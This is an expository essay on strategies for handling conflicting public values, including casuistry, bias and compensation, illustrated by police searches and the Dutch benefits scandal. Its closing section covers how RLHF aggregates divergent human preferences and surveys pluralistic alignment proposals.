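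Sunstein describes how the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission wrote guidelines for punishing crimes. They could not agree on a ranking of crimes by the punishment they deserved, and there was no evidence linking small differences in sentences to the amount of crime. So they gave up looking for a theory and based the guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences, giving specific reasons wherever they departed from it.

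Deciding narrowly has an advantage when some of the losers regard a value as sacred. Suppose a court upholds one search because the police had received a bomb threat. Sunstein thinks those who challenged it can accept this more easily than a ruling that public order outranks liberty, since their deepest convictions may still prevail in another case. He also argues that broad theories tend to overlook some of the values at stake. A theory of free speech based only on democracy, for instance, conflicts with firm judgements about particular cases.

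### Learning what is worth valuing

Researchers usually study cases to find causes or to understand how the people involved see the world. In an earlier article, *The Normative Case Study* (2006), Thacher argued that people can also use cases to learn which ideals to pursue. A reader may be sure of the right response to a detailed case even though none of the values he professes explains that response. He then has a reason to revise those values.

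A police manager who thinks only serious crime matters could read the Albany residents' complaints about boom boxes and come to believe that people have a claim to an orderly street, even if disorder never leads to a robbery. He could not have learned this from crime statistics, which measure how much crime there is, not whether disorder matters in itself.

In his later work on police force, Thacher draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people constantly revise their goals as they discover what it takes to achieve them. Some child protection agencies review a sample of their cases, which requires them to decide when one parent's violence against the other counts as a threat to the child. Everyone agrees that children should be safe, but the reviewers still have to work out what safety includes. This is close to specification, though the reviewers begin with the case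 rather than the wording of the goal.

Reading about a case shows what people value, but not whether they are right to value it. The manager still has to judge whether the residents have a good claim. A vivid story can also mislead him. Someone who has just read about Chasse may forget the people whom a quick arrest has saved, because prevented assaults don't get long reports. *Fieldwork in Political Theory* (2019) defends close observation as a way to question and refine our understanding of values, but also discusses the dangers of bias and of adopting the perspective of the people observed.

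### Do principles choose the cases?

Beauchamp doubts that cases can guide a choice without principles. Suppose one person will die without another's bone marrow. No number of added facts implies that the second person should donate it, unless we also accept some principle about helping others. He thinks paradigms depend on principles too. The protester's case became a paradigm because people already thought it wrong to hurt someone who threatens nobody, and someone who cared only about obedience to the police might have chosen a different one.

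Comparing cases raises a similar problem. Chasse, like the protester, posed no danger, but he ran away and the protester didn't. The two also differed in height and hair colour. A casuist needs a standard of relevance to decide which differences to ignore, and she can't get it from the facts alone.

Jonsen largely accepts this. He says that each case contains *maxims*, such as "do no harm", and that the casuist must decide which maxim should rule the case and how far. Beauchamp replies that maxims are principles under another name, so casuistry presupposes the approach it was meant to replace. Other casuists treat principles as summaries of what people have learned from cases. On their view, principles can help someone notice what matters in a new case but have no authority of their own.

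The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Both use general statements, and neither thinks one can deduce an answer from them alone. They differ over what to do when a principle conflicts with a confident judgement about a case. Beauchamp would sometimes change the judgement, while a casuist who treats principles as summaries would change the principle. Casuistry can also help decide which principle should prevail, which a list of principles can't do. "Do no harm" and "protect the public" were both relevant when an officer had to decide whether to chase Chasse, and the comparison with the protester gives a reason to put "do no harm" first.

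Comparing cases may gradually bring back the balancing that the chief wanted to avoid. Suppose he starts, as before, with a range of 10 to 50 searches for each assault prevented. A respected review concludes that 150 searches to prevent five assaults were better than doing nothing. If he accepts this, preventing one assault must be worth more than 150/5 = 30 searches. If he also accepts a second review, which finds that 200 searches to prevent five assaults were worse than doing nothing, it must be worth fewer than 40. His range is now 30 to 40, and enough reviews would narrow it to something close to an exchange rate.

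This would happen only if the cases differed in nothing except the numbers. Real cases also differ in whom the police searched, why, and what else they could have done, and a casuist may decide on those grounds without setting a rate. But a chief who consistently follows his own precedents will sometimes find that he has set a rate for searches. He can't then tell the lawyer that his method avoids setting one, and she would reject the first review outright.

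### Old mistakes and missing paradigms

A bad decision can spread from one case to the next. The old casuists allowed killing in self-defence, and some extended this by small steps until a gentleman could kill to avenge an insult. Beauchamp says that casuistry declined after 1650 because it became clear that people could use it to justify opposite conclusions, and he fears that modern casuists have no better protection against biased comparisons. Sunstein concedes that the Sentencing Commission, by using past averages, may likewise have preserved the ignorance or prejudice of earlier judges.

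Sunstein also replies that people can reject an old analogy more easily than a full theory. Lawyers once compared same-sex relationships to incest, and later generations could come to find the comparison bizarre. A court that had adopted a complete theory of equality in an earlier century might have left no room for such a change. But people do not drop a bad analogy just because they are free to. Sunstein notes that the women's movement and others that changed American constitutional law relied on ambitious theories. He thinks people should challenge one another's basic commitments when these rest on demonstrable errors or deny the dignity of all human beings. Casuists therefore have reason to welcome criticism from people who argue from principle.

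Casuistry also needs some agreement to start from. *Equity and Principles* contrasts the commission with the public debate about abortion, in which one side claims an unqualified right to life and the other an unqualified right to choose. Toulmin blamed the deadlock on the appeal to principles, and pointed out that Aquinas and the common law had treated abortion differently at different stages of pregnancy. But people may also disagree about the cases first and then turn to principles to explain why.

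Benjamin reports a less favourable test, in which a hospital ethics committee spent two years on whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse a lifesaving blood transfusion. Other adult Witnesses could refuse one, and some committee members thought pregnancy made no difference. Some of the physicians regarded the fetus as a second patient and could not in good conscience accept a refusal. For them, the closest comparison was presumably a child whose parents refuse blood on its behalf. The committee members could have agreed about both the other adults and the child and still disagreed about which case was closer to the pregnant patient's. In the end the committee only described the competing principles and left the decision to the patient and her clinician.

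A casuist can fairly answer that the committee at least found out where it disagreed, though that would not have told a doctor what to do. *Getting Down to Cases*, John Arras's discussion of Jonsen and Toulmin, also raises concerns about how their method deals with consensus and indeterminacy. Casuistry seems most useful to groups that disagree about general values but share many judgements about cases. In the park example, the lawyer and the commander might both accept bag searches at airports and reject nightly searches of every home. But if he thinks the park is more like an airport and she thinks it is more like a street outside somebody's home, these shared judgements will not settle their dispute.

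### Time, skill and equal treatment

Toulmin writes that for about the first 300 years of Roman history, a college of priests settled disputes without citing rules or giving reasons. This worked because Rome was a small city whose people shared traditions and trusted the priests. As the city grew, junior judges had to take on some cases, and because people trusted them less, their rulings had to be consistent. Law schools also needed rules to teach, and officials needed them to run an empire.

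A large police department faces similar pressures. In Portland, detectives, internal affairs, the training division and the officers' own commanders all review each police shooting and death in custody. A review board then advises the chief, and a separate city office can examine the whole process, often with outside consultants. Few departments could give that much attention to every search in a park. Sunstein points out that precedents save time later, because busy people need not reconsider everything. But somebody still has to judge the first cases carefully and notice when a new one differs.

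An officer with ten seconds to act can't look through past cases, so she has to practise comparing them in training, as a doctor learns from earlier patients to recognise what is wrong with the next one. A police department could also use its reviews to show her options she had not considered, without declaring one of them always right. Such a review doesn't have to settle as much as one that sets a binding precedent, but it also gives a teenager in the park less idea of what the police may do to him.

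Two officers who learned from different cases may treat the same behaviour differently. Toulmin cites the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, who observed that people resent a programme when they find it treats people elsewhere differently. Rules protect better against favouritism, and against an officer who sees a threat in one teenager and high spirits in another.

Strict rules can also be cruel. Toulmin describes a disabled woman whose social security payments did not cover her food and rent. She started a telephone answering service from her bed, and when the local office found out, it cut her benefits and told her to repay part of what she had received. She later killed herself. A television reporter said there should be a rule to prevent such things, but Toulmin thought officials needed the discretion to see that her case was different. A department can keep firm rules for the cases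 it understands well, such as the ban on using a Taser against passive resistance, and give officers more discretion elsewhere. It would then need to publish its reasons for treating unusual cases differently, so that outsiders can check whether it applies those reasons to everyone.

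## What other ways of coping are used, and how do they compare in practice?

A police department that has no time to compare cases may pick one value and stop thinking about the other. In *Value Conflict and Policy Change*, Jenny Stewart called this *bias*. She added bias, *hybridization* and *incrementalism* to the cycling, firewalls and casuistry that Thacher and Rein had described. She claimed that governments face thousands of competing values at once and need some way of dealing with them, but not that these six responses explain all policy change.

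### Bias, hybridization and incrementalism

Bias often develops without anyone deciding on it. If a city promotes police officers for reducing assaults, the officers may gradually stop noticing complaints. Stewart's example, as de Graaf reports it, is the dominance of market-minded economics in Australian and New Zealand policy advice. Advisers who take efficiency for granted as a goal can easily overlook the loss of fairness it causes.

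Bias means ignoring one value entirely, whereas under absolute priority the less important value is still used to choose between plans that are otherwise equal. A department with a bias towards liberty does not consider the assaults at all, so its officers know exactly what to do and the public knows what to expect of them.

In hybridization, policies or practices based on different values operate side by side. This often happens because a new government inherits its predecessor's programmes and adds its own. Under business-style reforms of the public service, for example, officials had to be efficient and responsive while still meeting the older expectation that they be neutral and professional. Serving both sets of values may lead officials to invent something better, but a policy that endorses all the competing values may also give them little guidance. "Sustainable development" covers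 both economic growth and environmental protection, and a planner who believes in it still has to decide whether to allow a particular road.

Incrementalism gradually gives one value more emphasis. Suppose the police search 1,000 people a year without grounds, and the chief expects his officers to revolt if he bans such searches. He could instead cut the searches by 10 per cent each year, to about 590 in the fifth year. Small steps provoke less opposition, and he can stop if assaults rise. However, officers who dislike the change may keep their old habits and wait for a new chief. The police would also search nearly 3,700 more people without grounds during those five years.

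### How preventing fraud overrode everything else

De Graaf's main example of bias is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Any benefits scheme has to pay people quickly and cheaply but also refuse people who aren't entitled to the money. Voters can get very angry when it fails at either. After fraud by a Bulgarian gang, Dutch politicians concentrated on preventing wrongful payments and gave the tax authority 25 million euros for 200 extra inspectors.

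The authority also installed a new computer system to run checks. The researchers Ranchordas and Scarcella, whom de Graaf quotes, say it wrongly labelled more than 26,000 parents as fraudsters, a disproportionate number of them from immigrant backgrounds. When automatic risk selection flagged a parent, an official examined the file by hand but rarely corrected the result.

Officials who noticed the harm did not feel free to act on it. They believed elected politicians had chosen to prioritize fighting fraud, and in practice they mainly tried to protect the minister. The law also did not let them make exceptions, so an official who applied it correctly could still ruin a family that had made one mistake on a form.

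A parliamentary committee later blamed politicians' desire for efficient administration and the political and public demand to prevent fraud, which had produced laws that left little or no room for individual circumstances such as innocent errors. The judges acknowledged that they too had failed the families by trusting the authorities too much. The coalition resigned in January 2021, and the same parties returned to office a year later, after an election.

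Two other countries had similar scandals. Australia's "Robodebt" programme aimed to recover 1.7 billion Australian dollars in overpaid benefits over five years. It compared benefit records with tax returns and often assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly through the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and was then unemployed for six months would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight while claiming benefits. After a court found the programme unlawful, the government had to start repaying more than a billion dollars to over 400,000 people.

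In Norway, the welfare agency denied benefits to at least 4,100 people because they had travelled within the European Economic Area, although European rules allowed them to do so. Some of them went to prison. The courts upheld the agency's decisions for years.

The Norwegian case fits the idea of bias least well, because an agency that wasn't obsessed with fraud could also misread European law. De Graaf chose all three cases because they ended badly, so they can't show how often bias leads to disaster. The Dutch case does show how bias can lead to disaster. Information about the harm reached people inside the ministries, but those who could have changed the policy had no political reason to do so.

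### Floors, silence and compensation

Researchers have since added many more strategies. One is to set a *floor*, a minimum level for each value, instead of trying to maximize them all. The chief could tell the commander to prevent as many assaults as he can with no more than 20 unjustified searches a month. The commander would not need an exchange rate to follow this order. But the chief still has to explain why he chose 20 rather than 30, and the lawyer would insist on zero. Floors can also conflict. If the city also demands no more than five assaults a month, there may be no plan that meets both limits.

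A *gag rule* keeps the disputed subject out of debate. Council members who are divided over the searches might agree not to discuss them until they have passed a budget. This lets them work together on everything else, but it favours whatever the police are already doing.

Staff can also pass a conflict to a higher level of the organisation, which researchers call *escalation*. Leaders do the reverse when they adopt a deliberately vague policy and leave the hard choices to the people who carry it out. De Graaf thinks coalition governments increasingly do this, because parties that disagree can all sign a text that hides their disagreement. The Dutch train staff who had to choose between a crowded platform and a crowded train were in much the same position as people carrying out a vague policy.

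Another strategy is to compensate the losers. When Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport got permission to expand, nearby residents received insulation to reduce the noise in their homes. People who think quiet has no price may accept this more easily than cash, because it restores some of the quiet they lost. But promised compensation is not always delivered. When an extension of Rotterdam's harbour destroyed a nature reserve, the plan to create new nature elsewhere never materialised. Compensation can also be expensive to arrange. For every euro paid to people whose houses were damaged by earthquakes from gas extraction in Groningen, the bureaucracy cost another 74 cents.

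Both sides can also settle for a *compromise*, as the British committee on embryo research did. *In Defence of Moral Pluralism and Compromise in Health Care Networks* (Raus, Mortier and Eeckloo, 2018) considers how health care institutions with different values can work together. It distinguishes compromise from a merely pragmatic arrangement in which the institutions avoid ethical reflection.

Some strategies suit particular settings. *Value conflicts in co-production* (Aschhoff and Vogel, 2018) examines six ways of coping when citizens and professionals provide a service together. One of these, which de Graaf calls regulation, combines formal and informal rules with a greater say for citizens in decisions.

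### What Dutch officials and health workers did

De Graaf compares five case studies carried out in the Netherlands between 2011 and 2020. They covered a municipality, a hospital, the police, senior civil servants and university teachers. He studied the municipality and the hospital with Huberts and Smulders. The researchers looked for dilemmas because they assumed that a choice is hard only if both values matter to the person making it.

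Across the five studies, the most common conflict was between efficiency (saving money) and effectiveness (getting the job done). Transparency and lawfulness also often conflicted with effectiveness. In the municipality, one alderman described a road that would help businesses on the edge of a village but cut the villagers off. Hospital staff reported fewer conflicts. Most of these were over the treatment of individual patients, though the conflict between efficiency and accountability also stood out.

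Many of these were probably not deep value conflicts. A teacher who lacks the time to mark essays carefully has to trade quality for speed, but she would gladly accept more time. The classification is also uncertain. De Graaf says that the conflict between efficiency and effectiveness was the most frequent in all five studies, but in his earlier article on the police he says that the conflict between transparency and effectiveness was the most common in the municipality.

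*Social Media and Value Conflicts* (De Graaf and Meijer, 2019) gives the clearest account of which strategies people used. It draws on 52 interviews in five regional police units about difficult decisions involving social media. One researcher classified the conflicts and strategies, and a second checked the results. Bias appeared 19 times, hybridization 13, casuistry 9, and cycling and incrementalism 4 times each. Nobody used firewalls. The researchers had expected officers to prefer flexible strategies because social media were changing so quickly, but bias is one of the more rigid ones.

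The police had too little time to investigate most of the crimes people posted online, so efficiency took priority. They also needed a prosecutor's permission to scan somebody's public profile, so lawfulness took priority, even when journalists already knew what detectives were not allowed to look up. Officers were often unsure what the law allowed, so favoring one value did not always give them the clarity that bias is supposed to provide. Community officers who used Twitter wanted to answer residents without spending too much time on it, and ended up tweeting in their free time. Social media managers suggested replacing personal accounts with team accounts, which would have been a kind of firewall.

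These examples fit the idea of bias only loosely. Police who obey the law have not necessarily chosen a strategy, and officers who complained about unsolved online crime had clearly not stopped caring about it. The counts are also a poor guide to how often police use each strategy. De Graaf and Meijer did not choose their respondents at random, counted a conflict only once per unit, and warned that the sample was too small for statistical purposes.

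Oldenhof, Wehrens and Bal (2022), in *Dealing With Conflicting Values in Policy Experiments*, studied local experiments in Dutch health care, in which professionals, citizens and policymakers disagreed about what made an experiment worthwhile. To avoid imposing their own list of values, the researchers asked people what they thought made an experiment good. They identified six strategies:

- *colonization*, or imposing one group's standards on everyone else
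- *prioritization*, or putting some standards first for a time
- *pilotification*, or setting up a niche outside the normal system
- *short-cutting*, or selecting participants whose views are likely to converge
- *compromising*, or settling on a concession, perhaps only for a time
- *organizational enmeshing*, or creating joint bodies that represent different standards.

Over time, the participants moved from top-down strategies that excluded some values to more inclusive ones. That is encouraging, but including more people's values does not guarantee better care. De Graaf notes that these strategies closely resemble the older six. For instance, he treats colonization as bias and prioritization as cycling, which seems right. He also treats short-cutting as a special kind of casuistry, which is harder to accept, because choosing people who are likely to agree doesn't require comparing cases.

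### Comparing the strategies

De Graaf reviewed the known advantages and drawbacks of Thacher and Rein's strategies and Stewart's, and the known conditions for their success. The first six rows of the table draw largely on that review.

| Strategy | What it protects | What it costs | When it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Clear instructions | The neglected value | Mistakes are easy to reverse | Nobody acts on warnings |
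| Hybridization | A place for both values | Strain on staff | Staff have time to experiment | Fine words hide poor results |
| Incrementalism | Peace during a change | Delay for people already suffering | Facts are uncertain or opposition is strong | Staff keep their old habits |
| Cycling | Concentration on one value at a time | Repeated reorganisation | Neglected values recover | Damage is permanent |
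| Firewalls | A defender for each value | Shared learning | Tasks are easy to separate | Two institutions clash over one case |
| Casuistry | Attention to each case | Time and skill | People agree about clear cases | Bad precedents spread |
| Floors | A minimum of each value | Gains that would breach a floor | Severe neglect is the main danger | No plan meets every floor |
| Gag rule | Cooperation on other matters | Open debate | Something more urgent is at risk | Silence protects a bad policy |
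| Escalation | Front-line staff from impossible choices | Delay | A superior has the authority to decide | The superior sends it back |
| Vague policy | Agreement among leaders | Guidance for staff | Details can safely wait | Staff make hidden choices |
| Compensation | People who lose out | Money and administration | The losers accept the offer | It insults them or never arrives |
| Compromise | Part of what each side wants | The rest | Both sides can concede something | One side accepts no concession |
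| Balancing | A view of all gains and losses | Precision about things with no price | People roughly accept a common rate | Figures conceal disputed weights |

The evidence for these judgements is thin. De Graaf's review covers 11 publications, four of which he wrote or co-wrote. The publications are mostly case studies and theory, and several of the cases come from the Netherlands. Interviews can show how officials understand their choices, but not whether another strategy would have worked better in the same conflict.

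The categories also overlap. The benefits scandal can count as bias or as one half of a cycle, and a firewall between departments may create a bias inside each of them. Researchers would therefore struggle to calculate a success rate for each strategy. *Working With Value Complexity in Healthcare* describes research that treats values as something people negotiate in daily practice. If that is right, what people count as success may change while they are using a strategy.

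Few studies measure outcomes. In *Value Conflicts in Public Organizations*, Jensen, Schott and Steen (2021) point to the need to understand how value conflicts affect the attitudes and performance of public service professionals. A government could learn more by introducing a hardship clause in randomly chosen benefits offices first, then comparing wrongful repayment demands, undetected fraud and staff turnover with those in the other offices. The results would not settle how much fraud is worth tolerating to spare one innocent family a wrongful demand, but they would give people who disagree about that better evidence.

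### The case for weighing costs and benefits

Research on these strategies grew out of dissatisfaction with balancing. But an ordinary cost-benefit analysis might have exposed some of the failures much earlier, because an analyst has to list the people a policy affects, including those it will harm by mistake, and estimate how many there are.

Suppose 100,000 parents claim a benefit and 2 per cent of them commit fraud. If a check catches 90 per cent of the fraudsters but also wrongly accuses 5 per cent of the honest parents, it catches 1,800 fraudsters and accuses 4,900 innocent people. Nearly three quarters of the accused are innocent, so a minister who had seen such an estimate could hardly claim that honest parents had nothing to fear.

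Putting even a rough price on a harm can show how large it is. If each of the 26,000 false accusations in the Netherlands caused only 10,000 euros of harm, the total would be 260 million euros, more than ten times the 25 million spent on extra inspectors. The policy might have prevented enough fraud to justify that harm, but its supporters would have had to show that it did. Isaiah Berlin wanted people to admit what they sacrifice, and a published estimate makes the sacrifice harder to deny than a vague policy or an unspoken bias.

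De Graaf fears that technical methods hide choices between values. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Dutch government justified most of its decisions by citing an advisory team made up entirely of medical experts, although the measures also affected people's freedom and livelihoods. This is a good reason to distrust governments that use expert advice to avoid defending such choices. But medical advice is not a cost-benefit analysis, which would have to include those other effects to be done properly.

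Such an analysis can still mislead by counting a euro as equally valuable to a rich family and a poor one, or by leaving the price it puts on liberty in an appendix that hardly anyone reads. The analyst can reduce these risks by showing who gains and who loses, and by repeating the calculation with different prices.

She can also leave out the price and report only the rate of exchange at which a plan becomes worthwhile. For the chief's light plan, that rate is 20 searches for each assault prevented. The council can then debate that figure in public. The lawyer would reject any such rate, but she needs the analysis as much as the commander does, because it includes an estimate of how many people the plan would wrong.

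## Whose values should an AI system serve when people's ends conflict?

An analyst can leave the weighing of searches against assaults out of her report and let the council argue about it, but a developer who trains an AI system to maximise a single score cannot leave the question open. Suppose the city uses such a system to draft patrol plans for the park. The score ranks every pair of plans. If the light plan scores the same as doing nothing, the score treats one assault as equal to 20 searches, even if nobody chose that figure. The developer could avoid setting such a rate by giving liberty absolute priority, but that would decide the dispute in the civil liberties lawyer's favour.

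Chatbot developers often base the score on people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and say which is better. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method treats disagreement as noise around a judgement that everyone shares. If people really disagree, the reward model still merges their views into one ranking, and the details of the training determine whose views prevail.

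### How training can overrule a majority

Suppose 100 people compare three answers to a question about park safety. Answer A supports searching everyone, B recommends installing street lamps and searching people only on suspicion, and C says the police should stay out of the park. A majority of 55 people rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A *Borda count* gives each answer two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third.

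| Answer | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 110 | 55% |
| B | 55 | 90 | 145 | 72.5% |
| C | 0 | 45 | 45 | 22.5% |

B wins because nobody ranks it last. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that, under certain conditions, the usual way of training a reward model puts answers in the same order as a Borda count. The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r is an answer's score:

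share of people who prefer y to z = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a wider gap predicts a larger majority. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the comparisons as closely as possible. Each answer's predicted share of wins, averaged over its opponents, then equals the share it actually won. A higher score gives an answer a higher predicted share, so an answer that won more of its comparisons must have a higher score.

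In the example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. They predict that 63 per cent of people prefer B to A, when only 45 per cent do, and that 82 per cent prefer B to C, when everyone does, so the two errors cancel out. No set of scores could match all three comparisons, because A beats B and C by the same margin, which would require B and C to have equal scores even though everyone prefers B to C.

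The next stage of training can greatly amplify a small difference in scores. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, the chatbot's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give A or B, B becomes 1.7 times as likely as A when β is 1, and about 200 times as likely when β is 10.

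### When the result holds, and what researchers have found since

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. Developers also often replace the individual judgements on each pair with the majority's verdict before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then follows *Copeland's rule*, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so using majority verdicts changes the winner to A.

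B may well be the better choice, since a Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable. But it can neglect a minority with much at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose including the information takes one point of benefit from each of 80 rich students and gives ten points to each of 20 poor students. The net gain is 120 points, but 80 of the 100 students prefer the answer without it. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, although the usual training does rank answers by average benefit if benefits vary between people in the same way for every answer.

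This is a serious limitation when values conflict deeply. A comparison records which answer the lawyer prefers, but not whether she would accept the other answer in exchange for anything, so her refusal counts the same as somebody else's mild preference. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split between strong opposing preferences. Even that measures only how much people care, not whether they would refuse to trade.

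People can also gain by misreporting their views. If the 55 supporters of A claim to prefer C to B, the totals become 110 for A, 100 for C and 90 for B, and A wins. Adding reworded copies of an answer can have the same effect. If there are nine almost identical versions of A and people are evenly split among them, each version wins 51 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 50.5 per cent. Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to answers that have many near-copies, but the developer then has to decide which answers count as similar.

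Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a simple class of reward models, which score answers by their shared features, can even rank one answer above another that everybody prefers. This problem may be fixable. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy found a way to reweight the training so that the model respects unanimous preferences and consistent majorities.

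Training can merge two values just as it merges two groups of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which people had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher 52 per cent of the time. One trained only on harmlessness did so 4 per cent of the time, but it was useless at recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions. A model trained on both scored the harmful reply higher 25 per cent of the time.

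They then trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. The more successful version reduced the 25 per cent to 13 per cent and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. The range made the conflict between the two values visible. But judging an answer by its lowest plausible score gives great weight to whichever value counts most strongly against it, and somebody has to decide that this much caution is right.

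### Choosing a voting rule openly

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should deliberately choose the rule for combining people's views. A developer could ask a jury to rank several answers and combine the rankings by a published rule before training the reward model. Developers could use social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, to check in advance which rules let people gain by misreporting their views and which can give a different result when a near-copy of an answer is added.

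Social choice theory cannot identify one voting rule as correct. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A. A Borda count elects C. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then elects A by 12 votes to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which forms a cycle, so the ranked pairs method ignores the narrowest majority, A over B, and elects B.

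The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He required such a rule to

- work for any combination of individual rankings
- produce a ranking that is complete and transitive
- rank A above B if everybody does
- rank A against B using only people's preferences between those two.

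Only a dictatorship, in which the collective ranking places A above B whenever one particular person prefers A to B, meets all four requirements. A Borda count breaks the last requirement. In the park example, A would have beaten B by 55 points to 45 if nobody had thought of answer C.

Even given Arrow's theorem, some voting rules are better than others. Conitzer and colleagues think the general lesson is to weaken the last requirement, since other options can carry relevant information. Another response is to use a *maximal lottery*, in which the system chooses at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer or lottery would beat it on average in a head-to-head vote. With the 23 voters, it gives B about 64 per cent of the time, A 27 and C 9. In the park example it always gives A, which wins every head-to-head vote. Theorems reported by Halpern and colleagues imply that, if people's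 choices reflect their preferences fairly reliably, the worst loss of overall benefit is at least about twice as large under RLHF as under a maximal lottery.

But the lawyer's objection does not depend on which rule the developer uses. She thinks a search without suspicion wrongs the person searched, so the support of 55 people out of 100 gives her no reason to accept such searches. Defenders of voting can answer that the city has to decide somehow and that counting people equally is fairer than letting a developer decide. That is a strong reason to let people vote, but it does not show that every question should be put to a vote.

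### Principles that people who disagree could accept

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, looks for principles that people could accept despite their different values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he argues that finding the true moral theory would not settle what AI systems should do. Following John Rawls, he expects reasonable people to keep disagreeing about how to live. Many of them could not be persuaded of the true theory even if someone found it, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them.

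Gabriel considers whether human rights could supply principles for AI. Some people support these rights because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights promote welfare, so their shared support would be an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense. Gabriel also considers Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their social position or moral beliefs. He thinks people in this situation would probably want AI to be safe, would perhaps want opportunities for human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who benefit and those who lose out.

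He doubts, however, that a real consensus exists yet. A review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but the meanings of these terms varied considerably. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Human rights raise a similar difficulty. Rights not to suffer violence have wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support.

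The commander and the lawyer could both sign a principle requiring respect for human dignity and still disagree about the searches. The veil of ignorance does not resolve their disagreement either. People behind it would know that they might turn out to be the person assaulted or the person searched, and would still have to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other, which is what the commander and the lawyer could not agree on.

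Gabriel has since put more emphasis on how people arrive at the principles. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he and Geoff Keeling argue that AI should follow principles that come out of fair processes, and that these can vary with the context. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) similarly proposes that AI systems use quicker approximations of what the parties would agree to, since full deliberation about every decision would take too long. Both proposals make agreement easier to reach than a universal code would, but they still need an account of what to do when a fair process ends with one side refusing.

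### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

A chatbot does not always have to choose between people's values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways one system could serve people who disagree. Each would lead to a different response to a resident who asks whether the police should search everyone in the park.

An *Overton-pluralistic* system gives all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society regards as acceptable. The resident would read both the commander's case and the lawyer's. This suits someone who is still making up her mind, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues warn that if the window is too wide, the system will give a false impression of balance. If it is too narrow, the system might treat the lawyer's refusal to trade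 as extreme and leave it out.

A *steerable* system faithfully adopts the perspective that a user or organisation specifies. The legal office could ask it to argue from the priority of liberty. It is hard to tell whether such a system has adopted a set of values or only copies the conclusions those values usually lead to. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how language models reach organisational decisions and found that, in one domain, the models' answers were about equally accurate even though the models differed greatly in how well they followed the intended reasoning. The difference in reasoning might affect the answers only in an unfamiliar case. Steerability also does not settle who may steer the system when the commander and the lawyer share it.

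A *distributional* system gives each answer about as often as people in some reference group do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where the left side is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, the right side is the proportion of people who give that answer, and g is the reference group. In the park example, the system would support the searches 55 per cent of the time. That would be useful for simulating a survey. But the city's residents, its police officers and the teenagers who use the park would each give a different distribution, and choosing among these groups is part of the original question.

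All three forms work better for describing views than for acting on them. An AI system that controls a gate in the park cannot both require a search and let someone through without one. If it followed the distributional model, it would randomly select 55 of every 100 visitors to be searched, which neither the commander nor the lawyer wants. The three forms are still useful, because much of what people ask chatbots for is information or argument, but the problem grows more serious as people let AI systems make decisions for them.

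### Different systems for different communities

If one system cannot act on both views, each community could have its own. Joel Leibo and colleagues argued in 2025 that designers should expect moral disagreement to persist and should let communities adapt AI systems to their own norms. People already expect different behaviour in a courtroom and at a comedy club, and few think either is wrong. Under this approach, a neighbourhood that welcomed searches and another that hated them could each have a system that followed local rules, and neither would have to persuade the other.

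Conitzer and colleagues make the same point with the example of a group choosing a restaurant. If the diners disagree strongly, they can split up instead of forcing a minority to eat somewhere it dislikes. But they add that splitting up may divide people unnecessarily, and that a national government may need one system for everybody. Systems with different goals may also come into conflict when they interact.

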